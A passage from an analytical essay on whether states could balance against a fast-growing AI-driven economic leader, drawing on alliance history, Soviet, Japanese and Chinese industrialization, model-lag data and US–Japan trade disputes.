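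Potential partners may have quarrels with each other, and they may disagree about which state is the main danger. Kaufman and colleagues point out that weakening one potential hegemon can help another rise. A middle-sized country today could reasonably worry that working against the United States would help China, or the reverse.

Finally, some states expect to gain by joining the winner, which Schweller calls bandwagoning for profit. Italy entered the Second World War in June 1940, when France was already collapsing, hoping for a share of the spoils. A leading state can encourage this by offering good terms to a few rivals and leaving the rest too weak to resist. Kaufman and colleagues expect only the weakest states to join the leader outright. Middling states will probably hedge, cooperating with the leader while encouraging others to take on the burden of resisting it.

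### Land powers, trading powers and ancient empires

The historical record supports Walt more than Waltz. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied great-power alliances over the past five centuries. European states often formed coalitions against the continent's strongest land power, but much less often against the leading sea power, which was usually also the leading economy. The more the sea power dominated, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it were. Great powers were more likely to ally with it than against it, and they did so in larger alliances.

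The blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) quotes the article's explanation at length. Large armies can cross borders, seize territory and overthrow governments. Sea powers such as the Netherlands and Britain had smaller armies and mostly wanted markets. Other governments resented these powers' control of trade but did not fear for their own survival. They could also gain by siding with the richest state, which might help them against a more dangerous neighbour. By this account, it isn't surprising that no great coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War.

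This suggests that an American lead in AI would meet little organized resistance at first. But there have been only a handful of leading sea powers in five centuries, and at least one of them, Britain, did face a coalition when France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought it during the American War of Independence. More importantly, the explanation depends on the leader being unable to threaten other great powers at home. If AI let the leader disable another country's armed forces or take control of its networks, that country would have the same reasons for alarm that European states had about a large army next door.

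China, by contrast, has land borders with 14 countries, a large army, and territorial disputes with India and several maritime neighbours. By Levy and Thompson's reasoning, a Chinese lead would probably provoke a coalition sooner than an American lead of the same size.

Kaufman and colleagues tested Waltz's theory outside modern Europe, in eight studies of international systems that include the ancient Middle East, Greece, Rome, India and China. If the theory is universal, coalitions should have kept these systems balanced. Instead, one state repeatedly came to dominate. States facing a rising power often responded too weakly and too late, either because they left the task to other states or because the reforms that would have strengthened them would also have hurt powerful people at home. Better administration also helped conquerors turn new territory into more power.

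These cases are about conquest, and the editors leave a proper study of economic causes for later, so the cases are only indirect evidence about an economic leader. They do show that even the threat of conquest, which should be the strongest reason to unite, has often failed to produce a coalition in time. The historian Ludwig Dehio attributed modern Europe's escape from domination to the arrival of new powers from outside, above all Russia and the United States, but today's system is global, so there would be no outside powers to stop its leader.

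In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), the political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that the stronger versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence. A weaker version, in which states face some pressure to balance but may not succeed, is still plausible.

### From alarm to alliance

The table gives estimates of how long some well-known coalitions took to form. The first date marks an event that should have alarmed at least some of the eventual partners. The second marks when the main partners were fighting together or had settled the terms of their cooperation. Both dates are judgement calls.

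| Coalition | First clear alarm | Working alliance | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Napoleon | May 1803: Britain and France return to war | August 1813: Austria joins Britain, Russia and Prussia | 10 years |
| France and Russia against Germany | June 1890: Germany lets its treaty with Russia lapse | January 1894: both governments have approved a military convention | 3.5 years |
| The Entente, with Britain added | June 1890: the same event | August 1907: Britain and Russia settle their disputes in Asia | 17 years |
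| Against Hitler | March 1935: Germany announces conscription | January 1942: 26 countries sign the Declaration by United Nations | 7 years |
| NATO | March 1947: Truman asks Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey | April 1949: 12 countries sign the treaty | 2 years |
| The Quad (United States, Japan, India and Australia) | May 2007: officials from the four countries first meet | None: members have no commitment to defend one another | 19 years so far |
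| China and Russia | April 1997: a joint declaration calls for a multipolar world | None: they have no mutual-defence treaty | 29 years so far |

Napoleon's enemies formed their first alliance quickly. Austria joined Britain and Russia in 1805, only two years after the war resumed, but Napoleon defeated the Austrian and Russian armies that December. Prussia stayed out until 1806 and then lost most of its army within weeks. By 1812 both Austria and Prussia were supplying troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia. Scholars still disagree about whether European states were balancing against France in these years, since so many of them cooperated with it when that served their interests better. The large powers took ten years to all fight together against Napoleon, and they managed it only after he had lost his army in Russia.

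The 17-year figure for the Entente overstates the delay in one respect, because Britain was not very worried about Germany in 1890. It became alarmed when Germany began building a large battle fleet under laws passed in 1898 and 1900. Counted from those laws, the delay was seven to nine years. Britain first had to settle colonial disputes with France and Russia, which had been its main rivals for decades. Even in 1907, it did not promise to fight for either country.

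The coalition against Hitler faced most of these obstacles. Britain, France and Italy agreed to oppose German treaty violations in April 1935, but the agreement fell apart after Italy invaded Ethiopia that October. Britain relied heavily on the French army. In August 1939, British and French officers went to Moscow to negotiate an alliance, but the talks stalled because Poland would not let Soviet troops cross its territory. Stalin signed a pact with Hitler instead and took the eastern half of Poland. The Soviet Union joined the war against Germany only after Germany attacked it in 1941, and the United States joined only after Japan attacked it later that year.

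NATO formed much faster, but its Western European members were joining the strongest economy in the world against a poorer rival, with the Americans paying much of the cost. That fits Levy and Thompson's finding that states tend to side with the leading sea power, and NATO's speed is weak evidence of how fast the same countries could organize against that power. NATO also had no working joint command until 1951.

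The recent groupings formed in response to China are looser. The Quad lapsed after its first meetings and resumed only in 2017. AUKUS, which Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, is meant to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but the first are not due until the 2030s. The United States already had defence treaties with Japan and Australia, so a coalition in the region would build on existing alliances. India has avoided making a similar defence commitment.

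China and Russia, two large states that openly dislike the United States' leading position, are the closest case to the kind of coalition that would matter if it pulled further ahead economically. They have increased their trade, held joint military exercises and coordinated at the United Nations, but almost three decades after their declaration neither has promised to fight for the other. France also objected to American dominance in the 1990s. Its foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said in 1999 that all of French foreign policy aimed at a world of several poles, yet France stayed in its alliance with the United States. Some scholars call this kind of diplomatic resistance "soft balancing", while others consider it ordinary friction between governments.

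A list of famous alliances leaves out attempts that failed. The standard data set also covers only the treaties that states concluded, so for *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), the political scientist Paul Poast collected data on failed European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. His *Arguing about Alliances* (2019) compares the successful NATO negotiations with the Anglo-German talks of 1901, when Germany wanted Britain to join its existing alliance with Austria-Hungary and Italy. British leaders did not want to take on Austria's quarrels, and in 1902 they allied with Japan instead. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XII-7*, a discussion of the book, notes that many other negotiations since the Napoleonic Wars also failed.

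Pollmann, in *The Political Origins of Alliances*, compares eight alliances that formed with six negotiations that failed, to find out what kinds of concerns keep governments from signing. The cases were selected, so six out of 14 is not an estimate of how often talks fail. But failure is clearly common, so the times in the table are too optimistic as forecasts for a new coalition.

### How far a leader could grow in the meantime

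When growth gaps were small, rivals could delay this long without falling far behind. At its average pace, Germany's economy grew by about 13% relative to Britain's in the 17 years to 1907. The next table shows how much a leader would grow relative to its rivals over the same delays if the growth gap were much wider.

| Time to form a coalition | Germany over Britain, 1870–1913 | 13% growth against 3% | 30% growth against 3% |
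|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (NATO) | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 3.5 years (France and Russia) | 1.03 times | 1.4 times | 2.3 times |
| 7 years (against Hitler) | 1.05 times | 1.9 times | 5 times |
| 10 years (against Napoleon) | 1.08 times | 2.5 times | 10 times |
| 17 years (the Entente) | 1.13 times | 4.8 times | 52 times |

Suppose the leader produces a quarter of world output, and its opponents could form a coalition that produces half. Suppose also that the leader's economy grows 30% a year and theirs grow 3%. A coalition that formed as fast as NATO did would still be about a quarter larger than the leader, but one that took as long as the alliance between France and Russia would be smaller by the time it formed. If the leader grew 13% a year instead, it would take seven and a half years to catch up.

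Economic output is only a rough guide to whether a coalition would be useful. Several of the likely members have nuclear weapons, which could deter an attack long after their economies had fallen behind, and military strength lags output, which would give them more time. But a coalition formed on the last possible day would not have had time to build anything together.

An existing alliance could shorten the delay, because its members have already agreed on command structures, bases and how to share costs. Finland joined NATO less than a year after applying in May 2022. Sweden applied on the same day but needed almost two years because Turkey and Hungary held up its membership. But most alliances among rich countries include the United States. They would help a coalition form against a Chinese lead but would probably hinder one against an American lead, since its likely members depend on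 American protection.

Coalitions also form faster after an event that alarms all their members. In February 1948 Communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and three weeks later Britain, France and the three Low Countries signed a defence treaty that led to NATO. Britain had proposed such a treaty in January, so the coup hastened talks that were already likely. Rapid economic growth may not cause a similar shock if it builds up gradually, and governments that are making money from trade with the leader will have good reasons to believe nothing is wrong.

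By the time the lead is obvious, many countries may prefer to join the leader. Each would want to do so early, while its support still mattered to the leader. This fits Levy and Thompson's finding that coalitions became rarer as the leading sea power grew stronger. A coalition against a fast-growing leader would therefore probably have to form before most of its members were sure they needed it.

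### Middle powers and AI

In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos that democratic "middle powers" could work together to counter the breakdown of the international order. Emerson (2026) endorses the idea in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and why this has become a global necessity* and thinks the European Union would have to play a major part. Carney's proposal was not specifically about AI, but others have made similar proposals for AI. Most of these are meant to avoid dependence on the United States and China rather than to stop either country.

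The most detailed proposal is probably the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which calls for a group of "bridge powers" to build frontier AI together. The Paris Peace Forum, which also published the report, puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. By these figures, all countries other than the United States and China together have less than a seventh of the American total. The plan is therefore to pool computing power, talent and specialized data, and to choose lines of research that don't depend on matching the leaders' scale. The Oxford Martin School also sees a market for highly reliable AI, where countries with strong data protection and courts might have an advantage.

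Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* says that middle powers are already late and that no coalition of them could approach American spending. Private AI investment in the United States was close to $286 billion in 2025, and five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investments in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The paper advises middle powers to concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control matters more than price. That could preserve some independence, but it would do little to offset the leader's overall power.

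*The Moonshot*, by Leicht, describes what a full attempt at the frontier would require. Capital markets in middle powers are too shallow to pay for it, so governments would have to, and no single government could afford it. Leicht offers this as a plan for readers who believe in it and, for those who don't, as a demonstration of why it would never work. On either reading, a coalition would have to raise large sums before it had much to show for them.

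Supporters of such coalitions often mention Airbus, which European governments created to compete with Boeing. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) makes this comparison and adds a smaller, recent example, in which AI laboratories and cloud companies pooled computing power for Apertus, an open-source Swiss model. Airbus shows that this kind of cooperation can succeed, but also that it can be slow. It was founded in 1970, put its first aircraft into service in 1974 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. *AI Multilateralism*, also by Taylor and Tan, proposes a quicker 36-month path for a small coalition, starting with projects in areas such as energy trade and biosecurity. Even in that time, a leader growing at 30% a year would double in size relative to rivals growing at 3%.

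Companies can combine faster than governments. Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026) presents the agreement between the Canadian AI company Cohere and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha as an attempt to give middle powers an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. The deal still leaves both companies dependent on a chip supply chain that the United States and China largely control. Middle powers have some leverage over that chain, and an ongoing Bennett School project at Cambridge (2026) gives the example of ASML's chipmaking machines. Only a few governments would need to agree to use that leverage, so it would be quicker than building a rival AI industry, but the leader could also prevent it more easily by pressuring one of them.

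*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* makes the most confrontational proposal, that middle powers should form a coalition to deter anyone, including the United States and China, from building AI far more capable than people. It argues that a country that sides with a superpower can only hope the superpower will still respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive strategic advantage. That fear is sensible, and a threat to everyone's survival might unite countries that would not form a coalition over trade. But the members would have to confront the two largest economies at once, and many rely on one for defence and the other for trade. Each would have a strong incentive to let the others make the first threat.

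## Crash industrialization and copying the leader

A country that can't find allies in time can still build up its own economy and forces, which is called internal balancing. This needs no treaty, so nobody has to agree on who commands or who pays. The country keeps the factories it builds, so it has less reason to leave the work to others. It can also start before it is sure the leader is dangerous, since new factories are useful anyway. But it has to bear the whole cost itself.

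### What a build-up requires

Most of the cost is investment. If a country needs three dollars' worth of buildings and machines to produce one more dollar of output a year, investing another 3% of GDP adds about one percentage point to growth, as long as there are workers for the new machines. To grow 3 points faster, the country has to shift another 9% of GDP from consumption and other uses. Closing a gap of 10 points would take 30% of GDP, and closing a gap of 27 points would take 81%, which no government could extract. Extra investment can therefore offset an ordinary growth gap, but to keep up with a leader growing at 30% a year, a rival would also have to copy whatever made the leader's investment so productive.

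Money is the quickest thing to raise, because a government can increase taxes or ration consumer goods within a year or two. It can import machinery about as fast if it has foreign currency and willing sellers. Large factories usually take another two to five years to build. Skills take longer, since an engineer needs more than a decade of schooling and some years of practice. The state also needs officials who can collect the taxes and send steel and coal to the right plants. It can set up a planning ministry by decree, but the ministry will take years to become competent.

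### Meiji Japan

American warships pushed Japan into opening its ports in the 1850s. In 1868 a group of samurai overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, and formed a government in the name of the Meiji emperor. They feared foreign domination and set out to learn how Western countries had become strong. Many of the new leaders toured America and Europe from 1871 to 1873, and the government hired foreign engineers and teachers. Farmers paid for much of this through a land tax, introduced in 1873 at 3% of the land's value. The government cut the rate to 2.5% in 1877 after riots.

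Japan's push to industrialize had little visible effect for the first 15 years. Output per head grew by only 0.6% a year between 1870 and 1883, according to *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025). An earlier 2024 version of the paper reports that manufactures fell from 29% to 21% of exports in the 15 years after 1868. Their share then tripled between 1883 and 1896.

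Juhász and colleagues think the delay was largely due to how little technical knowledge was available in Japanese. In 1870, 84% of the world's technical books were in English, French, German or Italian, and Japanese had no words for many of the machines they described. The Japanese government produced a technical dictionary and paid for translations on a large scale. Of the translators the researchers could trace, 74% were government employees. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

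To test this explanation, they compared the wording of each industry's technical manuals with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. The more similar the wording, the more an industry had to learn from British inventions, so textile makers had a lot to learn and charcoal makers had little. Japanese industries with more to learn grew faster, but only after the translations appeared. In an industry one standard deviation higher on this measure, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity grew 1.2 points faster. Other poor regions did not show this pattern.

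This is good evidence that translation helped, though it comes from a single country that was also building railways and banks. Juhász and colleagues argue that many other countries built railways and banks without industrializing. Either way, the build-up was slow for a response to a crisis. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, 27 and 37 years after the Meiji government took power.

### The Soviet drive from 1928

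The Soviet Union tried to industrialize rapidly. In Kugler and Organski's table, its share of great-power output rose from 15.1% in 1925 to 20.8% in 1938, which implies that its output grew about 3 percentage points a year faster than that of the other great powers combined. That is four times Germany's growth advantage over Britain before 1914. Part of the increase in the Soviet share came from recovery after the civil war, and part from the Depression in the United States.

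Stalin's first five-year plan began in 1928. The state put its resources into steel, power stations and machinery, and bought foreign equipment and designs. The American architect Albert Kahn's firm designed hundreds of Soviet factories. By 1940 the Soviet Union made 4.5 times as much pig iron as in 1928, nine times as much electricity and 20 times as many machine tools, according to *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012).

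The government also forced peasants into collective farms and took their grain. *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2022) gives a range of 5 million to 10.8 million deaths in the famine of 1932–33. Ukraine had the most deaths, while Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its people. The state also deported about 2.5 million kulaks, the better-off peasants who resisted collective farming. The economic historian Robert Allen calculates that there was about as much food per head in 1932 as in 1929, when there was no famine, so he blames the state's distribution of food rather than an absolute shortage.

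Allen's *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution* uses a simulation to estimate how much each policy added to output. Allen started with the investment pattern of the 1920s and firms that hired workers only when it was profitable, then changed one policy at a time.

| Simulated policies | Soviet GDP in 1939 (actual 1928 GDP was 200.9) | Gain from the added policy |
|---|---|---|
| Investment as in the 1920s, profit-seeking firms | 240.6 | |
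| More investment in heavy industry | 290.3 | 21% |
| Firms also hire to meet output targets, and the state covers their losses | 348.3 | 20% |
| Collective farms as well | 364.6 | 5% |

Actual GDP in 1939 was 344.9, close to the last two simulations. Allen attributes this to the countryside having far more people than it needed, so that almost any factory job raised output. He concludes that industry would have grown nearly as fast if the state had kept the New Economic Policy of the 1920s, under which peasants farmed their own land and sold food on a market.

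Cheremukhin and colleagues reach a less favorable conclusion by comparing Stalin's economy with a projection of the Tsarist one, based on inefficiencies estimated from data for 1885 to 1913. Their 2013 working paper finds that Stalin's policies made Soviet citizens lose the equivalent of 24% of consumption between 1928 and 1940, then gain 16% after 1941. According to VoxEU, a site where economists summarize their research, the gain is an upper bound because it assumes that the Second World War never happened and that productivity returned to its pre-1913 growth rate. Even with that gain, a person born in 1928 would have lost 1% of lifetime consumption, not counting the harm from repression.

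Sergei Guriev says in Broadstreet's interview *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?* that Stalin's economy only slightly outperformed the Tsarist trend. In 1928, farming employed 87% of workers but produced only 48% of output. Moving a fifth of the workforce into industry should have raised GDP by 69% if productivity in each sector had stayed the same. But Stalin's policies reduced productivity in both sectors, which cancelled much of the gain.

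The disagreement depends mostly on how Russia's economy would have grown without the revolution. Allen points out that its growth before 1913 relied on high grain prices, which later collapsed, and he thinks it would have stagnated, as much of Latin America did. If he is right, projecting the old trend forward overstates how much Russia would have grown under the Tsars. But Allen and Guriev both think the country could have industrialized without collective farms, so the policy that caused the famine contributed little or nothing to Soviet power.

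Consumption is also the wrong measure for a government preparing for war. The Soviet Union made more tanks than Germany during the Second World War, using industry it had mostly built in the previous 15 years. The industrialization drive worked as internal balancing, but it did terrible and largely unnecessary harm. It worked only once, because by the 1950s the surplus of farm workers was running out. Growth in output per head fell from 3.4% a year in that decade to 0.7% in the 1980s. A rich country trying to catch up today has no such reserve of underused labour, unless AI and robots provide one.

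### China's Third Front and its bomb

China copied the Soviet approach, first with Soviet help and then without it. In the Great Leap Forward of 1958, Mao Zedong promised to overtake Britain in steel production within 15 years. Peasants left the harvest to make poor-quality iron in backyard furnaces, and tens of millions died in the famine that followed.

Mao began the Third Front in 1964 because he feared an attack by the United States. He later feared a Soviet attack too. The government built arms factories, steelworks and railways in the mountains of the interior, far from the coast and the Soviet border. By official figures, it spent 205 billion yuan on the programme between 1965 and 1980, about 39% of the country's investment in construction. Many plants were so remote that they could barely get supplies. The economist Barry Naughton estimated in 1988 that China's industrial output was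 10% to 15% lower than it would have been without the programme. The factories might have proved useful in a war, but neither country invaded. China's economy started closing the gap with America's only after 1978, when China opened to foreign trade and investment.

The nuclear programme was more successful. China decided to build a bomb in January 1955, lost its Soviet advisers in 1960 and tested its first weapon in October 1964. It tested a hydrogen bomb less than three years later. John Lewis and Xue Litai, who wrote a history of the project, put its cost up to the first test at about 10.7 billion yuan, a small fraction of what the Third Front cost. China was still poor and far behind economically, but it could build a nuclear deterrent in under ten years by concentrating its best scientists and scarce materials on one goal.

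### Copying weapons

The Soviet Union took four years to follow the United States with an atomic bomb. Its spies had provided a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by the middle of 1945, and its first bomb was close to a copy. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved one or two years. But the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors and plants to make plutonium, which took most of the four years. Prisoners did much of the construction.

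Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that modern weapons are much harder to copy than older ones. Germany matched Britain's new battleship, the *Dreadnought*, in about three years before the First World War. A modern fighter has hundreds of thousands of parts that must all work together. Fighter software grew from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22. Much of the knowledge needed to build a modern fighter is in the habits of experienced teams, so stolen blueprints don't reveal it. China's J-20 entered service about 12 years after the F-22, and for several years it relied on Russian engines.

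This seems right about jet engines, but it applies less well to a whole rivalry, because a country doesn't have to match every weapon its rival has. China, for example, has invested heavily in missiles that threaten American aircraft carriers, which is cheaper than building an equal fleet of carriers. The Gillis' argument also applies better to machines than to software, because someone who steals a finished AI model can use it without knowing how to make it.

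A country that acquires a technology may still not use it well. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2010 that military innovations spread slowly if they cost a lot or require armed forces to reorganize. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require relatively little reorganization. Aircraft carriers require both money and new ways of fighting, and few navies have mastered carrier warfare.

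Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, similarly argues that among whole economies, the country that spreads a general technology through the most industries gains more than the one that invents it or leads its most glamorous sector. Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914, but the United States trained far more mechanics and engineers to use new machinery across its industries, and its economy grew faster. If AI follows this pattern, a rival whose AI models are a few months behind could still gain more than the leader by adopting AI faster.

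### The lag between AI models

The best evidence on copying in AI comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones, and nearly all of the best closed models are American, so the gap between the two roughly measures China's lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

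Epoch measured the lag on each day by finding the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of simulated reruns of the data. If the best estimate of its score has to be higher, the lag is six months. On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, open models were 8 points behind on average. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make about that much progress, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

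Other measurements mostly fall in the same range.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnects, an AI newsletter | Epoch's index since DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 | 3 to 7 months |
| yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.4 on another index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
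| The same page, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |

The true lag is probably towards the upper end. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Leading companies also don't release all their best models. However, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an industry analysis, says that recent Chinese models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable.

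Following also takes fewer resources than leading. Epoch's rough estimates imply that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, took less than a tenth as much computation to train as GPT-5. It came out less than six months later and scored 148 on the index, against 150 for GPT-5. Developers can save computation through distillation, which means asking a stronger model many questions and training their own model to produce similar answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and Anthropic made similar accusations against several Chinese companies in 2026. It is hard to say how much of China's progress comes from distillation, because Chinese companies also publish a good deal of original research.

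Distillation requires access to the leader's models. If American companies kept their strongest models for their own research, Chinese developers would have to steal the models or find the methods themselves. The lag could then grow well beyond seven months, and outsiders might not notice because they couldn't test the hidden models.

### Chips, power and robots

A copied model still needs chips to run on, and computing capacity is already short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, yet demand for the output of AI models seems to be growing much faster than supply.

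China is years behind in chipmaking. SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, was making 7-nanometre-class chips by 2022, about four years after TSMC in Taiwan. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights examined a more advanced SMIC chip in a Huawei phone and found it still fell short of the 5-nanometre process TSMC had put into mass production in 2020. That suggests a lag of more than five years, although American export controls account for some of it.

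The hardest chipmaking machine to copy uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, and only ASML sells it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial production. This case fits the Gillis' argument well because the machine depends on thousands of specialized parts and on suppliers with long experience.

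China is in a much better position on electricity and robots. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its factories installed over half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. If growth from AI came to depend on physical production, the United States would have some catching up to do.

### Which lag matters when output compounds

If an economy is L years behind a leader that grows at a yearly rate g, the leader is (1 + g)^L times as large. The table applies this formula to the lag in models and to a five-year lag in chips and factories, assuming the two economies would otherwise be the same size.

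| Rival's lag | Leader grows 3% a year | Leader grows 30% a year | Leader doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.01 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 7 months | 1.02 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 5 years | 1.2 times | 3.7 times | 32 times |

At ordinary growth rates, a lag of a few months or even five years doesn't matter much. At 30% a year, a few months is still tolerable, but five years is enough to give the leader preponderance. Copying models quickly therefore supports Davidson's point that diffusion could keep rivals close, but only if chips and machines don't hold them back.

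If the lag is fixed, the leader's economy stays 3.7 times as large as the rival's once the rival also reaches 30% growth. The ratio keeps rising only if the lag lengthens or the leader's growth keeps accelerating. But a leader that holds this advantage for several years may be able to use it before the rival recovers, for example by cutting off the supplies the rival needs to catch up.

A country that starts with fewer chips will reach each level of computing capacity later than its rival, even if both have the same AI models and expand at the same rate. By the Paris Peace Forum's figures, the United States has about five times China's AI computing capacity, a difference of 2.3 doublings. If capacity doubled every year in both countries, China would reach each American level 2.3 years after the United States did. The same reasoning favours China in robots. A country with twice as many robots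 is one doubling ahead, and its rival can't close that gap by copying an AI model.

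## US economic pressure on Japan in the 1980s

Besides building up at home, a country can try to slow its rival through economic containment. The usual peacetime example is American pressure on Japanese industry, which intensified with limits on Japanese car exports in 1981 and lasted until the mid-1990s. The United States was the dominant state and Japan was catching up, but Japan wasn't a full challenger because it was an American ally and mostly content with the international order in which it had grown rich.

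### How far Japan caught up

At market exchange rates, Japan's economy was about 20% as large as America's in 1970, a third as large in 1985 and just over 70% as large at its peak in 1995. That implies Japan grew about 5 percentage points a year faster than America, the same as China's average lead over America since 1980. At purchasing power parity, the ratio rose only from about a third in 1970 to just over 40% in 1991, which implies Japan grew about 1 percentage point a year faster.

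The stronger yen that American officials had wanted made Japan's economy look much larger relative to America's when both were measured in dollars. On average, a dollar bought about 240 yen in 1985 but only 94 in 1995, so the yen's value in dollars rose by a factor of 2.5. The ratio of Japanese to American output rose by a factor of only 2.2. At the 1985 exchange rate, that ratio would have fallen to less than 30% by 1995, mainly because prices rose faster in the United States.

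Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips, which computers use to store data. Between 1978 and 1986, the American share of the world market for the main type, DRAM, fell from 70% to 20%, while the Japanese share rose from under 30% to 75%, according to *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996). Japanese chipmakers invested about 28% of their sales in plant and equipment between 1978 and 1985, compared with 16% for American ones. Many of the Japanese companies had close ties to a large bank, so they could keep building factories during slumps. Some in Washington also saw a threat to American power. *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security* (Borrus and Zysman, 1991) warned that relative economic decline and failing technological leadership would soon undermine that power.

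### Car exports and the Plaza Accord

In 1981 the Japanese government agreed to limit car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. *The Nixon Shock of 1971 and Today’s “Cheap Japan”* lists textiles, steel and colour televisions among the other goods on which American negotiators won concessions. With fewer cars to sell, Japanese companies charged more for each one, so part of what the limit cost American buyers became Japanese profit. The companies also switched to larger, more expensive models and built factories in the United States. According to Irwin, most of these disputes followed the same pattern, in which export limits protected some American producers for a while but also gave Japanese companies the money and a reason to improve their products.

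The United States next turned to the exchange rate. The dollar had risen by about 40% against other currencies between January 1981 and March 1985, making American exports more expensive and imports cheaper. James Baker, the treasury secretary, wanted to head off demands in Congress for tariffs. The Japan Times (2018) lists trade disputes at the time over goods including supercomputers, tobacco and rice. On 22 September 1985, ministers and central bankers from the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to weaken the dollar.

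According to Ito (2015), in *The Plaza Agreement and Japan*, an unpublished paper set a goal of lowering the dollar by 10% to 12%, and the governments planned to sell up to $18 billion in six weeks. The announcement alone had much of the intended effect. The yen rose by almost 12% within a week, and by the end of October the governments had sold only about $10 billion. The dollar had already been falling since February, so the agreement probably sped up its decline. Frankel (2015), in *The Plaza Accord, 30 Years Later*, treats the meeting as shorthand for a change in American policy that began when Baker took office that January.

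Japan was the most willing participant in the 1985 Plaza Accord. Its finance minister, Noboru Takeshita, offered to let the yen rise from 240 to 200 to the dollar, well beyond the shared goal. Ito thinks Japanese leaders hoped a stronger yen would ease the disputes over particular industries. But the yen kept rising and reached about 160 in the summer of 1986, although Japan had begun buying dollars in March to hold it down. In February 1987 the governments agreed at the Louvre to keep exchange rates near their current levels. The yen rose past Japan's preferred limit of 150 about a month later.

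The stronger yen didn't end the trade disputes. Frankel credits the change in American policy with reducing the overall trade deficit, but the Japan Economic Foundation says it affected the deficit with Japan less noticeably than the one with Europe. Currency traders learned to buy yen whenever trade talks broke down, because they expected the American government to push the yen up as a threat. In 1995, when the United States threatened a 100% tariff on Japanese luxury cars, the yen rose from 90 to 81 per dollar in under three weeks. Japan still refused numerical targets for buying American car parts.

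### Price floors and market shares for chips

In 1985 the market for memory chips collapsed, and most American producers stopped making DRAM. Their trade association complained to the government that Japan's market was closed, which could lead to sanctions. Several companies also filed complaints of dumping, or selling abroad below a fair price, which could lead to steep tariffs on Japanese chips. Facing deadlines in both cases at the end of July 1986, Japan agreed to most of the American demands that month.

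The Semiconductor Agreement mainly covered chip prices and foreign access to Japan's market. The US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company every quarter, based on its costs, and Japan was to prevent sales below it. American negotiators also expected Japan to stop cheap sales in other countries. In a secret letter, Japan recognized the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would supply "slightly above 20 percent" of Japan's chip market within five years. The two governments later disagreed about whether this was a promise.

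Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had to enforce the minimum prices, and the only way it knew was to restrict supply. At first, many companies ignored its instructions. The resulting price differences encouraged smuggling. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so a difference of $2 per chip was worth $50,000 a trip.

In April 1987 President Ronald Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools, saying that Japan had broken the agreement. The administration imposed $135 million of this in response to dumping in other countries and the rest in response to slow progress on market access. It lifted the dumping tariffs within seven months and the market access tariffs in 1991. The tariffs covered less than 0.5% of American imports from Japan, but they made Japanese companies take MITI's instructions more seriously. Irwin reports that some MITI officials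 were secretly pleased.

The price floors helped Japanese chipmakers earn an estimated $1.2 billion in profit on one-megabit memory chips in 1988 alone. In another estimate that Irwin cites, foreign producers gained $835 million, American producers gained $260 million, and buyers lost $1.2 billion. Texas Instruments and Micron had stayed in the DRAM market, but the other American companies that sold chips to other companies did not return to it. The higher prices instead helped South Korean companies such as Samsung enter the market.

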